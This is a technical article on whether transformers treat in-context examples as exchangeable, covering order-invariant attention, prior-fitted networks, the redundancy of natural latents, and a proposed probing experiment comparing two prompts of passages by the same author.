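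All these recent tests used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The results show that a network can make nearly ideal predictions without being exactly exchangeable, but they don't show how much the order of examples still affects the strongest models.

### Networks that ignore order

Transformers depend on order mainly because designers give them information about each word's position. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips with and without this information. Without it, and with the activations for the flips pooled in a way that ignores order, reordering the flips had no effect beyond rounding error. Reordering had a small effect with each of the four usual ways of encoding position.

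*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) explains why input order doesn't affect the result of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from its inputs, when there is no position information. Attention takes a weighted average of the inputs, and without position information each weight depends only on the content of the input. Reordering the inputs reorders the terms of a sum, which leaves the total unchanged.

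Prior-fitted networks for tables use this kind of symmetry. According to *EquiTabPFN* (2025), developers train such a network on artificial datasets, generating each one by drawing a hidden parameter and then drawing all the rows given that parameter, as in de Finetti's formula. The network can then predict missing entries in new tables without further training. *EquiTabPFN* adds another symmetry, so that reordering the categories to be predicted reorders the predictions in the same way.

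A network that ignores the order of its prompt can still make predictions that are not exchangeable. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small example. Suppose a model gives each of the first two coin flips a ⅔ chance of heads, then gives the third a chance of tails equal to the share of heads so far. This rule ignores the order of the first two flips. But if the first flip is heads, the second has a ⅓ chance of tails and the third has a 5/6 chance on average. These chances would be equal if the sequence were exchangeable.

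The symmetry therefore removes the penalty J for choosing an order, but doesn't ensure that predictions about several future samples are consistent with each other. An ordinary transformer can also store its work on earlier samples, but in a network where every sample attends to every other, each new sample changes all the earlier results, so they must be recomputed. In the experiments by Mittal and colleagues, the two designs did about equally well on sequences of the lengths used in training, but the ordinary transformer did about 10% better on longer ones.

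A single prediction isn't enough to show what information a model has about the latent. Mittal and colleagues compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same, unknown side. The chance of heads on the first flip is ½ for both, so telling them apart requires predicting a second flip given the first.

### Two sets of examples in separate prompts

If a probe recovers the count of heads from a prompt, the network has summarized that prompt, as any good predictor of exchangeable samples must. A natural latent must also be redundant, meaning that a different set of samples from the same source gives the same value.

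The count fails this requirement, as the exact total did for two batches of flips. With a uniform mixing distribution, the count of heads in 100 flips contains about 6.7 bits, and another 100 flips of the same coin provide only about 2.2 of them. A probe that predicts the count with an R² of 0.9998 has therefore found a variable that is mostly not redundant.

The artificial experiment in *Deep de Finetti* came closer to testing redundancy, because the probe's target was the true topic mixture, not a statistic of the document's words. If the probe finds the main topic of 83% of documents, then given two documents from the same mixture, it would find the main topic from each of them at least 69% of the time. The Wikipedia experiment doesn't support a similar conclusion, because the topic model had assigned each article's topics from the article itself.

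A direct test on real text could compare authors:

1. Choose 1,000 authors and collect two sets of passages by each. Make sure that no passage, or close copy of one, appears in both sets. Put the two sets in separate prompts, with the passages in random order.
2. For half the authors, train a linear map that predicts the activations after one prompt from the activations after the other. Keep the few directions that it predicts best as the candidate latent.
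3. For the remaining authors, measure how much uncertainty about the latent's value in one prompt remains after seeing its value in the other. This estimates the redundancy error.
4. Measure how many bits the model saves in predicting the second set of passages if it reads the first set beforehand. Then copy the latent's value into the activations, as in the experiment with coin flips, and measure the saving again. Any saving that remains estimates the mediation error.

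The researchers should repeat the third step with pairs of prompts from different authors. If the latent still agrees across a pair, it reflects the format of the prompts or the language in general. They should also compare against an untrained network, since a probe can find topics even there. The two sets should come from different websites, or the latent could reflect a site's habits instead of the author's.

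Coins would show how well the test works, because the correct results are known. With 100 flips in each prompt, an ideal learner would favour the same side in both prompts about 94% of the time, and reading one set would let it encode the other in 2.2 fewer bits. Coins would also show whether a failure comes from the network or the source. With 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin in each prompt, an ideal learner's two estimates of the bias would typically differ by about 2 percentage points. A model that discounts older flips with γ = 0.95 would give estimates about 11 points apart, although either set contains enough information to estimate the bias much more accurately.
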